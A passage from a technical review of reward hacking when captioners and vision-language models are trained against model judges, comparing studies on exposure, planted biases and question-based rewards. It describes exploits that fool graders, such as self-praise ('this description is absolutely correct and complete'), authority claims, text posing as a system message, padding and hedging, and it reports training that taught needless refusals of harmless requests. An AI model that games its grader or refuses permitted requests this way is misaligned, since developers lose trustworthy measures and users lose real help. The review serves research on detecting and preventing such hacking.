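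The public Capability benchmark, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure of correctness and coverage) for each kind of visual detail, also showed a loss:

| Kind of detail | Before reinforcement learning | Overall score, with reference | Overall score, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Identity of characters | 44.5 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Type of object | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
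| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Average of all nine kinds | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |

The two largest losses, in both versions, were in counting objects and identifying characters, where the captioner had been weakest from the start. That is what one would expect from a policy that learns to leave out risky claims. Suppose a wrong claim costs a caption *h* points, an omitted fact costs *m* points, and the policy would get a given fact right with probability *p*. Stating the fact then costs (1 − p)·h on average, and leaving it out costs *m*, so stating it pays only if

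p > 1 − m/h

If hallucinations and omissions carry the same penalty, the policy should state a fact unless it is certain to be wrong. If the penalty for a hallucination is twice as large, the policy should leave out anything it gets right less than half the time. If it is four times as large, that threshold rises to 75%.

The judge's prompt called for this imbalance. It included the instruction "Penalize hallucination more than omission", and it also told the judge not to reward length by itself. Coverage of the important content was among the grading criteria, but the prompt did not specify how much larger the penalty for a hallucination should be, which left the weighting to Gemini. Part of the result therefore comes from the instructions rather than from overall scoring. Weighting matters in the paper's own claim-based method, where changing the penalties for different errors moved the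 average number of omissions per caption between 0.49 and 0.92. The paper does not include a run with an overall score and equal penalties, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to the prompt's wording.

Whether to call this reward hacking depends on what the developers wanted. The captions fit the grading instructions quite well, but those instructions did not serve the goal of a detailed description. The UnifiedReward case is different because training produced almost empty captions even though that judge's prompt called for comprehensive ones.

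The model answered questions about images better even though it described them less fully, so its shorter captions did not mean that it recognized less in the images. Its average on five benchmarks of direct questions about images rose from 58.2 to 61.3 with a reference and to 60.1 without one. It had scored 66.9 before learning from Gemini's captions, so reinforcement learning may only have undone some of the damage from that stage. The researchers kept the vision encoder frozen throughout, so any change had to come from how the rest of the network used the encoder's output.

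A stronger judge seems to prevent the crudest failures without guaranteeing better descriptions. The evidence that it prevents them is thin, because the *ClaimDiff-RL* runs also differ from the earlier ones in the captioner's size, its prior training and the grading prompt. The paper also reports results from step 200 because performance got worse after that, under both its own rewards and the overall scores, so longer training might have given worse results.

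### Patterns in the captions

The table lists the habits captioners learned in these experiments. Some also occur under other kinds of reward. In *BalCapRL*, for example, removing a length penalty from the paper's own method made captions shorter than the untrained model's. The hedging figures come from runs with *ClaimDiff-RL*'s claim-based reward, because the paper reports none for its overall-score runs.

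| Pattern | Example | Feature of the score that it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse to brevity | Captions shrink to ":description" under UnifiedReward; under Gemini they leave out counts and identities | The judge prefers short captions, or a wrong claim costs more than a missing fact |
| Padding | The Qwen-judged caption of the Pew chart adds a section on possible implications | The judge takes length and structure as signs of thoroughness |
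| Hedging | "Possibly" or "A or B" where the image is clear; such phrases occurred at a rate of 1.75 per 100 words in *ClaimDiff-RL*, and 0.89 after the researchers added a penalty | A vague claim is hard to mark as wrong |
| Repetition | The same caption of the Pew chart returns to differences between age groups in four of its ten sections | A restated fact looks like additional detail |
| Talk about the description itself | "This image description is absolutely correct and complete", in the runs by Huang and colleagues | The judge accepts a statement of quality as evidence of quality |

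## Which flaws in a reward does training find, and how fast?

A judge usually has many flaws, and training exploits only a few of them. Under the same judge, for example, Huang's smaller captioners collapsed while the largest one improved. It is hard to learn why from an ordinary captioning run, because nobody knows the judge's flaws beforehand. Three teams have run controlled experiments in which they measured the flaws before training or planted them.

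*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used only mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues used only written instructions and health questions in their test environment, CHERRL. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions about images. None of these studies trained a policy to write image descriptions, so any conclusion about captions is an inference.

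### Exposure

A bad output can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = p · FPR

Here p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show a given pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. The exposures below are the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, calculated as p × FPR × the number of outputs per step, which is 256 in these experiments.

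The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and its only reward came from a judge that compared its answer with the correct one. The team studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier work had shown to fool such judges, including nearly empty outputs, random text, bare claims that the answer is correct, and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. The policy almost never wrote these on its own (19 times in 174,760 outputs), so the team taught it to produce them with a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these rates across three versions of the starting policy. A pattern common in one version was therefore rare in another, but it fooled the judge just as easily.

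The team ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and exploitation took hold in 12 of them. The pattern that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two.

Further runs with only two planted patterns show why both factors are needed. The table lists two of these runs, both with the same judge.

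| Run | Pattern | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| A | Explanation without content | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Explanation without content | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The judge accepted the empty explanation 90% of the time in both runs, yet the pattern lost in run A and won in run B. Examining only the judge would have led to the wrong prediction in run A, as would examining only the policy in run B. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs of this kind.

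Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. In the 12 main runs, the number of steps before the first exploit took hold was about 280 divided by its exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. In the two-pattern runs, the first exploit took hold sooner, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps.

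A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse guide to whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned for checking answers with the model it was made from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had already reported that model-based judges did better than fixed rules on static tests of mathematical answers but were easier to hack during training.

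Fixing one flaw at a time didn't help much either. In four runs, the team added a rule that rejected a single pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the model still learned the same pattern as before. When the rule blocked that learned pattern, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different one.

Exposure predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In several runs a second pattern took over this way, in one case just 10 steps after the first. A judge's worst flaw may therefore appear only after training has settled on a lesser one.

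The same measurement should be possible for captions. A developer could sample a few thousand captions from the starting policy, count how many end in self-praise, and have the judge score those with and without the ending. Lyu's team used 4,000 samples for each starting policy and difficulty level, about 5% of the outputs in one training run. Because the judge grades captions on a scale rather than accepting or rejecting them, the developer would have to measure how many points the ending adds. Such a count might have explained why only the smaller captioners in Huang's experiments collapsed.

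### Why hard prompts invite exploits

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. Among runs that started from the planted policies, exploitation appeared in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems, which the policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group, giving each accepted output a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is q, so an accepted output lies 1 − q above it. The standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), and dividing gives the advantage:

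A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

(The 7 appears because this version of the standard deviation divides by one less than the group size, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the earlier examples.) If the judge accepts one output in eight, q is 0.125 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 0.75 and the advantage is 0.54. A worthless answer that the judge accepts is thus reinforced more than four times as strongly when every honest attempt in its group has failed as when five other outputs are also accepted. In the actual runs, the average difference was about 2.6-fold.

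Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on the difficulty of the problem. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average output in its group. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of all outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A pattern that fools the judge half the time is therefore well above average on hard problems but below average on easy ones, where training makes it rarer.

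Lyu and colleagues built this into a refined score, p(FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)), which has the same form as the product of probability and advantage in the theory of Shang and colleagues. The refined score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for plain exposure and 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. The false-positive rate alone therefore separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones quite well, but it is much worse for predicting which dangerous pattern will dominate.

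The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which weakens the evidence on difficulty, and all of these results come from one small policy with planted habits. But the arithmetic applies to any task. In captioning, a hard problem would be an image on which ordinary captions score badly, such as a dense chart or a page of small print. If a caption earns a few points there by ending with a claim that it is complete, those points may lift it to the top of its group. They are less likely to do so on a simple photograph, where the other captions already score well.

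### Flaws that accompany good answers

The patterns in Lyu's experiments replace the answer altogether. A captioner is more likely to write a real description and add something the judge likes, and CHERRL covers this case. Wang and colleagues add a bonus of known size to a judge's score:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

The clean score comes from a judge that grades the response against a list of criteria. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing phrase, and explicit self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

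Recording the clean score separately let the team see when training began to exploit the bonus. They placed the onset at the step where the training reward exceeded the clean score by about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
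| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | None | – | – |
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Format | None | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. For example, if one in ten successful responses contains self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9. If one in six unsuccessful responses does, the odds are 1 to 5. The ratio is then (1/9)/(1/5), or about 0.56, close to the values for self-praise in the table. A ratio of 1 would mean the feature is unrelated to success.

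Except for the format bias, features with a ratio near 1 or above took over early. Self-praise took over last in both tasks. The team attributes this to the clean score, which already rewards good responses and so helps their features spread, whereas features of poor responses have to spread despite those responses' low clean scores.

This is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. The two slowest cases are both self-praise, which may also have been rare at the start, and the team suggests rarity as the reason two settings showed no hacking. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often a feature occurs, while Lyu's results suggest that frequency matters a great deal. The 60-step window ends just before the earliest onset, at step 68, so training may already have affected the ratio.

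The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words in health answers from step 133 to step 70, but moved the onset for the format bias only from step 316 to step 262. The format also spread slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of responses whatever the bonus. When asked directly for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. A policy is slow to exploit a flaw if it has trouble producing the text the flaw rewards.

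All six hacked models scored lower on the test closest to their training task than a model trained without a planted bias, which scored 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for health. Self-praise lowered scores the most in both tasks, leaving the models well below where they were before training (31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health). Models trained with the other two biases in health answers still improved, but by less than the model without a planted bias.

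A general benchmark graded by a language model would have missed some of this damage. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers in pairs, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. (The clean score is a model's judgment too, though when two members of the team graded a sample themselves, they differed from it by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

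Length would probably be an early exploit in captioning, because better captions mention more facts and so tend to be longer. Self-praise isn't linked to quality in this way and might appear only after hundreds of steps, so a developer who checked a trial run at step 200 could easily miss it. Nobody seems to have measured these odds ratios for captions.

### Reward hacking with images

Yao and colleagues trained open Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on images paired with requests. The models were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the results as the study's "oracle", or stand-in for the truth.

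The study's main measure is the reward hacking rate, the share of the trained model's responses that the oracle labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but counted only among responses that the training reward scores higher than the model's response from before reinforcement learning. Suppose the oracle labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, so the reward hacking rate is 40%. If the training reward scores the new response higher in 50 cases, and 30 of those are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%. Hacking is then more common among the responses the reward counts as improvements than among the model's responses overall.

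The newly rewarded failure rate was the higher of the two in several settings, and Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure doesn't quite show this, because it can also count failures that existed before training. For example, if the model needlessly refused a request before training and refuses it in fewer words afterwards, the reward goes up because it penalises length, and the refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure. Direct comparisons of responses from before and after training are better evidence. After training on the study's weakest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse response than before in 54.9% of cases, according to the oracle.

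That reward, which the team calls outcome-only, checks little more than whether the response contains a refusal. A refusal scores +3 on a risky request and −1.5 on a harmless one, and an answer scores the opposite. If the policy gives a request probability *p* of being risky, its expected score is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above one third. In the training set 36% of the requests were risky, so a policy that ignored the images would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything. The length penalty further favors short refusals.

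The answer-aware reward weakens this incentive by adding up to 3 points for words that also appear in a reference answer. A stock refusal of a harmless request loses most of those points. Like the old captioning metrics, this reward measures word overlap, and it still doesn't use the image. A third version adds a keyword check of visual evidence. The table gives the reward hacking rate for each reward on 320 clear-cut requests.

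| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. With it, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses improved slightly on average, although 26.4% of them became worse.

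Adding borderline requests to the training and test data raised the hacking rate. For the smallest model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, which scores refusing a borderline request higher than answering it. It also rose under the answer-aware reward, from 25.5% to 30.6%, even though that reward scores answering higher.

These rates measure refusals more than perception, because the oracle's instructions define hacking mostly as needless, stock or overcautious refusal, along with ignoring the request. A response that answers a harmless request but misreads a number in the image would not clearly count as hacking. The results show how a badly balanced reward distorts a decision, much as the heavy penalty for hallucinations taught the *ClaimDiff-RL* captioner to leave out facts. They don't measure how often training teaches a model to describe things that aren't in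 the image.

### Do larger models hack less?

Larger models hacked the reward less in Yao's experiments, though under the outcome-only reward nearly all of the improvement came before 8 billion parameters. A larger model can probably tell more reliably which images are risky, so it can earn the reward without hacking it more often. The hacking rate also includes needless refusals that training didn't cause, and larger models may have started with fewer of them.

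Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from model size in a study of text, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak grader with a list of criteria. As training went on, they asked three stronger judges whether a model deserved credit for the criteria on which it had just begun to receive it. The share that all three rejected started at about 39% and rose by roughly 25 percentage points at every model size.

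A stronger grader made a bigger difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues used one to train the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of undeserved credit stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

The judge's ability also mattered in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026), which trained very small policies on school mathematics with judges that didn't see the correct answer. After 100 steps, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98 to 99% of the wrong answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 78 to 86%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge 47 to 54%. But across families, even judges of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters) differed widely in how far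 policies could fool them. The effect of the policy's size was mixed.

The wrong answers that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge were coherent. In one, the policy worked correctly through a word problem about drawings and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A caption can fail in the same way, by describing a chart fluently but giving one wrong number. Stronger judges increasingly resist the cruder exploits. One recent judge with 35 billion parameters accepted essentially only one of Lyu's 14 patterns, and another with 27 billion accepted none of them more than 1.5% of the time. Plausible mistakes are harder to catch because the judge has to check the content.

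### The algorithm and the training recipe

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 for nearly everything else. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes the clipping rule and the averaging over tokens.

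| Algorithm | Reward hacking rate, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

The team suggests that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, and a calculation supports this for their reward. If one output in a group of eight earns 5 points and the other seven earn −1, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.5. If the rewards were 1 and 0 instead, RLOO would give it an advantage of only 1, while GRPO would still give it about 2.5. A caption judge usually produces scores between 0 and 1, so GRPO could stop diluting extreme rewards or even amplify them relative to RLOO.

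DAPO complicates the explanation, because it normalises rewards as GRPO does but still did as badly as RLOO at the smallest size. GRPO also raised its reward most slowly of the three at that size, so some of its apparent resistance may be only because it had made less progress when training stopped.

Other training choices also affect when hacking starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models learned to write code in environments with known loopholes. Sampling more outputs per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as expected if the timing depends on the number of rewarded exploits per step. Moving from easy to hard problems could also make it start earlier, perhaps because honest successes become rare once only hard problems are left. This agrees with Lyu's result on difficulty.

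In the same runs, exposure did not reliably predict how soon hacking would take over. A policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to be dominated by hacking, and repeated runs of the same recipe also differed. The starting rate of hacking should have predicted the onset fairly well, because a successful exploit in these environments always earned full reward. The evidence better supports using exposure to tell which flaw a given policy will exploit first than using it to compare policies.

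*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training on a fifth of the original data sped up the whole process, including the hacking of the judge. The model's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at correct mathematics. Using a small captioning dataset therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a bad habit that it applies to every image.

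Long training may also change how a model responds to being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that later checkpoints of one OpenAI training run were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewarded. When taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, a late checkpoint broke a promise 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an early one. When taught that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke a promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one.

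### Does checking visual evidence help?

To correct a reward that ignores the image, Yao and colleagues tried two ways of adding one that checks it. In the keyword version, another model first listed what each image contained, about 19 items on average. The added reward gave points for mentioning words from the list and took points away for words found neither in the list nor in the reference answer. With this addition, the hacking rate of the 2-billion-parameter model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%.

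In the other version, Qwen3-VL-235B checked during training whether the image supported the response's main claims, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The team says it changed only the verifier, and concludes that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

The experiment changed the task along with the verifier, using the keyword check on the safety requests and the judge on questions about charts. It also replaced both the keyword bonus and the penalty for unlisted words with a single grounding score. The starting rates were far apart, at 25.5% and 10.0%.

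Another problem is that Qwen3-VL-235B was both the judge during training on charts and the oracle that measured hacking afterwards. A policy trained to raise this model's scores would probably get higher scores from it later, even if the policy had learned only what the model tends to score highly. The safety experiments used a separate judge and oracle, but the oracle was still a model, and there was no large set of human ratings to check it against.

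The keyword result is the better supported half of the comparison because the rate rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The smallest increase is only about seven of the 320 test requests and would mean little by itself. The team attributes the increases to keyword stuffing, which a word list allows because a response can mention a knife without saying anything true about it. But the runs didn't test the bonus for listed words separately from the penalty for unlisted ones, so either could be responsible.

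The 1.5-point fall with the vision-language judge is weak evidence that a better verifier solves the problem. A fair test would use both verifiers on both tasks, with the same reward terms, and have people or an unrelated model grade the results.

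## Can questions answered from the caption replace the judge?

CapRL rewards a caption when a text-only answerer, a language model that never sees the image, can use the caption to answer questions about the image. This is one response to unreliable verifiers, because no model has to grade the caption or check it against the image. Xing and colleagues compared CapRL with their two judges.

### From caption to reward

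Before training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five multiple-choice questions about each image, with an answer key. The policy never sees these questions. It receives the image and an instruction to describe it, and GRPO samples a group of captions. For each caption, the training program draws one of the image's questions at random, shuffles the answer options, and gives the question and the caption to the answerer, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It does this N times, and the reward is the share of correct answers:

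R(c) = (1/N) · [r(c, q_1) + … + r(c, q_N)]

Here c is the caption, q_k is the question in draw k, and r is 1 if the chosen option matches the key and 0 otherwise. Shuffling the options matters because language models tend to choose certain positions in the list, whatever the caption contains.

Suppose an image has five questions with four options each. A caption settles three of them, or 60%, and contains nothing about the other two, so the answerer guesses. The expected reward is

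0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

A caption that settles a share s of the questions earns 0.25 + 0.75s on average, so an empty caption earns 0.25. This baseline doesn't distort training by itself, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it, but the guessing adds noise. A caption that settles four of the five questions has an expected reward of 0.85. With eight draws for each caption, it scores higher than the 0.70 caption about two times in three and lower about 15% of the time. These errors are random, so they mostly slow learning.

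### Which questions stay in

Some questions need no caption. If one asks for the colour of a stop sign, the answerer will get it right whatever the policy wrote. CapRL therefore keeps a question q with answer a only if a model M answers it correctly with the image I and wrongly without it:

kept questions = {(q, a) : M(q, I) = a and M(q) ≠ a}

M is Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Because a single answer can be right by luck, M tries each question four times with the options reshuffled. The team keeps questions that M answers with high accuracy when given the image and low accuracy without it. About 75,000 images remained after filtering. A captioner trained on rejected questions averaged 1.1 points lower than one trained on the same number of accepted questions. The gap may be so small because the strict filter also rejects many questions that give away only a little of the answer.

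The other half of the filter has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that is then trained as the policy, so it removes most questions that the policy could not already answer from the image. The remaining questions mainly train the policy to write down what it can already recognize. This is useful for a captioner, but it is a different skill from recognizing more in the image.

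### What a false claim costs

Suppose one question asks how many chairs are in the picture, and the policy would state the right number with probability p. If it states a number, the answerer picks the matching option, and the expected reward on this question is p. If the caption doesn't mention the number, the answerer guesses and earns 0.25. Stating it therefore pays whenever

p > 1/4

CapRL's reward encourages the captioner to state anything that has better than a one-in-four chance of being right. The threshold is even lower when the captioner's wrong number isn't among the answer options, because the answerer then has to guess, as it would if the caption gave no number. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, by contrast, a judge instructed to penalise hallucinations more than omissions trained the captioner to leave things out.

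The reward doesn't penalize a false claim that no question tests. A long caption might make 40 claims, while its image has at most five questions. The policy isn't given the questions, so each further detail has some chance of answering one and little chance of lowering the reward, unless it contradicts the rest of the caption or makes the small answering model less accurate. This may also be why CapRL's captions so often keep their closing boast about what "a pure text model" could do with them, which earns no reward but isn't penalized either.

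### Captions that match a much larger model's

A text-only model answered questions from eleven benchmarks using only image captions. It averaged 48.3 with captions from CapRL, a 3-billion-parameter captioner, the same as with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 44.9 with captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. CapRL's captions led to higher scores than the 72B model's on infographics (64.8 against 60.8), but lower scores on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams (36.4 against 39.9).

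Because the test has the same form as CapRL's reward and nobody had trained the 72-billion-parameter model for it, this result isn't independent of the training objective. Equal caption scores also don't imply equal perception, since a caption can omit details that the model can recognize. The larger model had generated CapRL's training questions and answers, so its choice of which image details to test had already shaped the smaller model.

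The size of the gain also depends on the starting model. In CapRL++, the June 2026 extension of the method to video, Penghui Yang, Long Xing and colleagues also trained the newer Qwen3-VL-4B on images. On four benchmarks used in both experiments, its average score on questions answered from captions rose by about 2 points, compared with 7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Perhaps newer models' captions already include more of what is in the image, which leaves less room for this reward to improve them.

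### Captions as training data

A better test of the captions is to train another model on them. Xing's team pretrained new vision-language models on about a million captioned images and tested them on twelve benchmarks. These models answer from the image itself, so the test doesn't use a text-only answerer and is independent of CapRL's reward. The table gives results for the smallest of three model designs. ShareGPT4V-1M and DenseFusion-1M are widely used caption datasets.

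| Captions used in pretraining | Average of twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-1M | 56.7 |
| CapRL captions for the same images | 58.7 |
| DenseFusion-1M | 57.1 |
| CapRL captions for the same images | 59.9 |
| CapRL-1M, a random sample from CapRL-5M | 59.7 |
| CapRL-5M, five million images | 62.0 |

CapRL-1M beat DenseFusion-1M by 2.6 points here and by 2.0 and 2.2 points in the other two designs. The comparisons on identical images rule out the choice of pictures as the explanation. The gains were uneven. With DenseFusion's images, the new captions raised the infographics score from 49.4 to 55.0, but the score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 62.5 to 62.3.

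This is the best evidence for CapRL, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The paper doesn't test captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning, and those captions might already have beaten the older datasets. The comparisons also use the same number of images but not the same amount of text, and longer captions give the model trained on them more to learn from.

For video pretraining, CapRL++ replaced the GPT-4o captions in one dataset with its own, and a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.9. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks that involve identifying when an event happens, where the average rose from 12.5 to 25.9. The new captions include timestamps, which the training reward encouraged. On the other five benchmarks, the average rose by 2.0 points, close to the gain from images.

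### How many questions does it take?

In their ablations, the teams vary one setting at a time and test questions answered from captions on five image benchmarks and three video benchmarks. The results for the number of questions per item come from runs on 20,000 images and 10,000 videos.

| Setting | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| One question per item | 48.0 | 45.2 |
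| Two questions | 48.5 | – |
| Three questions (images) or four (videos) | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Eight questions | – | 46.5 |
| N = 1 draw per caption | 47.3 | 43.9 |
| N = 2 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| N = 4 | 48.4 | 46.0 |
| N = 8 | 48.3 | 45.7 |

Training with one question per image gained 7.4 points, compared with 7.9 for three. The policy writes its caption without seeing the question, so the only way to do well over thousands of images is to cover the kinds of detail that questions tend to ask about. One question per image is enough to show what those are, even though it barely tests whether a given caption is complete. Captioners trained only on charts and documents also improved on natural-image benchmarks.

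Results improved as the number of draws (N) increased to about four. The team attributes the weaker results with one draw to the answerer's bias toward certain option positions, but noise from guessing would also have this effect. The differences between N = 4 and N = 8 (0.1 points for images and 0.3 for videos) are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

### A length limit that starts at 2,048 tokens

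The tendency toward long captions showed up in the team's own training. Without a limit, captions kept growing, and more than 30% of them ran into the maximum length and broke off. CapRL++ adds a term to the reward that depends on a caption's length L in tokens:

- L up to 2,048: the term is 1
- L between 2,048 and 3,072: the term is 1 − (L − 2,048)/1,024
- L above 3,072: the term is 0

With this term, caption length settled into a stable range. Scores on several video benchmarks stayed about the same with the shorter captions, so a lot of the removed text can't have carried useful information. Generating captions during training also became about 9% faster.

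However, the limit of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, is very loose. If every caption in a group is shorter than that, each receives the same bonus, which has no effect under GRPO. A policy could pad a 300-word description to four times its length without losing the bonus. The term prevents runaway growth, but it doesn't reward conciseness or address the criticism in *BalCapRL* that CapRL's captions are long and that an LLM judge rates them lower.

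### Do the longer captions contain more errors?

CapRL++ includes two tests that don't resemble its reward. On HAT, a benchmark for hallucinations in image captions, training raised the coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7, above Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 69.7. The factuality score rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, below the larger model's 83.8. On this evidence, CapRL teaches a model to report much more at about the same accuracy.

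The video results are less favourable. An LLM judge compared each caption with a reference and measured recall (the share of the reference's content that the caption covers) and precision (the share of the caption's content that the reference supports).

| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
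| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The team points out that the judge counts true details in a dense caption as errors when a shorter reference leaves them out. This surely explains part of the drop. But for Dream-1K the team had already generated more detailed references with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and relaxed the matching for visually plausible details, and precision still fell by 7 points. A plausible detail may also be false, so the relaxed matching could have hidden some hallucinations. The team accepts that longer captions bring occasional hallucinations.

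Tang and colleagues are more critical, listing overly verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning. In one of their training curves, correctness falls markedly late in training while the reward keeps rising. They attribute this to the policy learning to answer the questions while making up details that the questions don't check. This would be expected with CapRL's reward, which doesn't penalize such details when they are false.

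Tang's team measured a much smaller effect in CapRL's finished captioner. They split its captions into single statements, had a vision-language model check each one against the image, and averaged the results over nine sets of images. The captioner scored 66.91 for correctness, compared with 67.77 for the model it started from. The drop is less than one point, and correctness on charts rose from 61.73 to 63.86, though the team calls the overall result a significant increase in hallucination. HAT shows a change of similar size in the opposite direction. CapRL's training probably did not change the share of false statements in its captions much.

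If a caption becomes three times as long and the same share of its statements is false, it contains three times as many false statements. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A model pretrained on millions of captions may average out many of the errors, but a person who relies on a single description of a chart can't.

Tang's team also had a judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, compare captions from CapRL and its starting model with captions from three other models. CapRL did better, scoring 17.56 to the starting model's −6.89. *BalCapRL* reports the opposite order. The two papers used different judges and opponents, and their disagreement is one more sign that a judge's overall preference is a poor way to decide which captions are better.

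### Adding a reward for correctness

CCCaption, the method of Tang's team, combines two rewards. The completeness reward works much like CapRL's, except that four vision-language models write the questions, about ten per image, and a filter favours sets of questions that differ from one another. For the correctness reward, a model splits the caption into short statements, and Qwen3-VL-2B gives up to five of them a score between 0 and 1 for how well the image supports them. The total reward is

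R = α · R_completeness + (1 − α) · R_correctness

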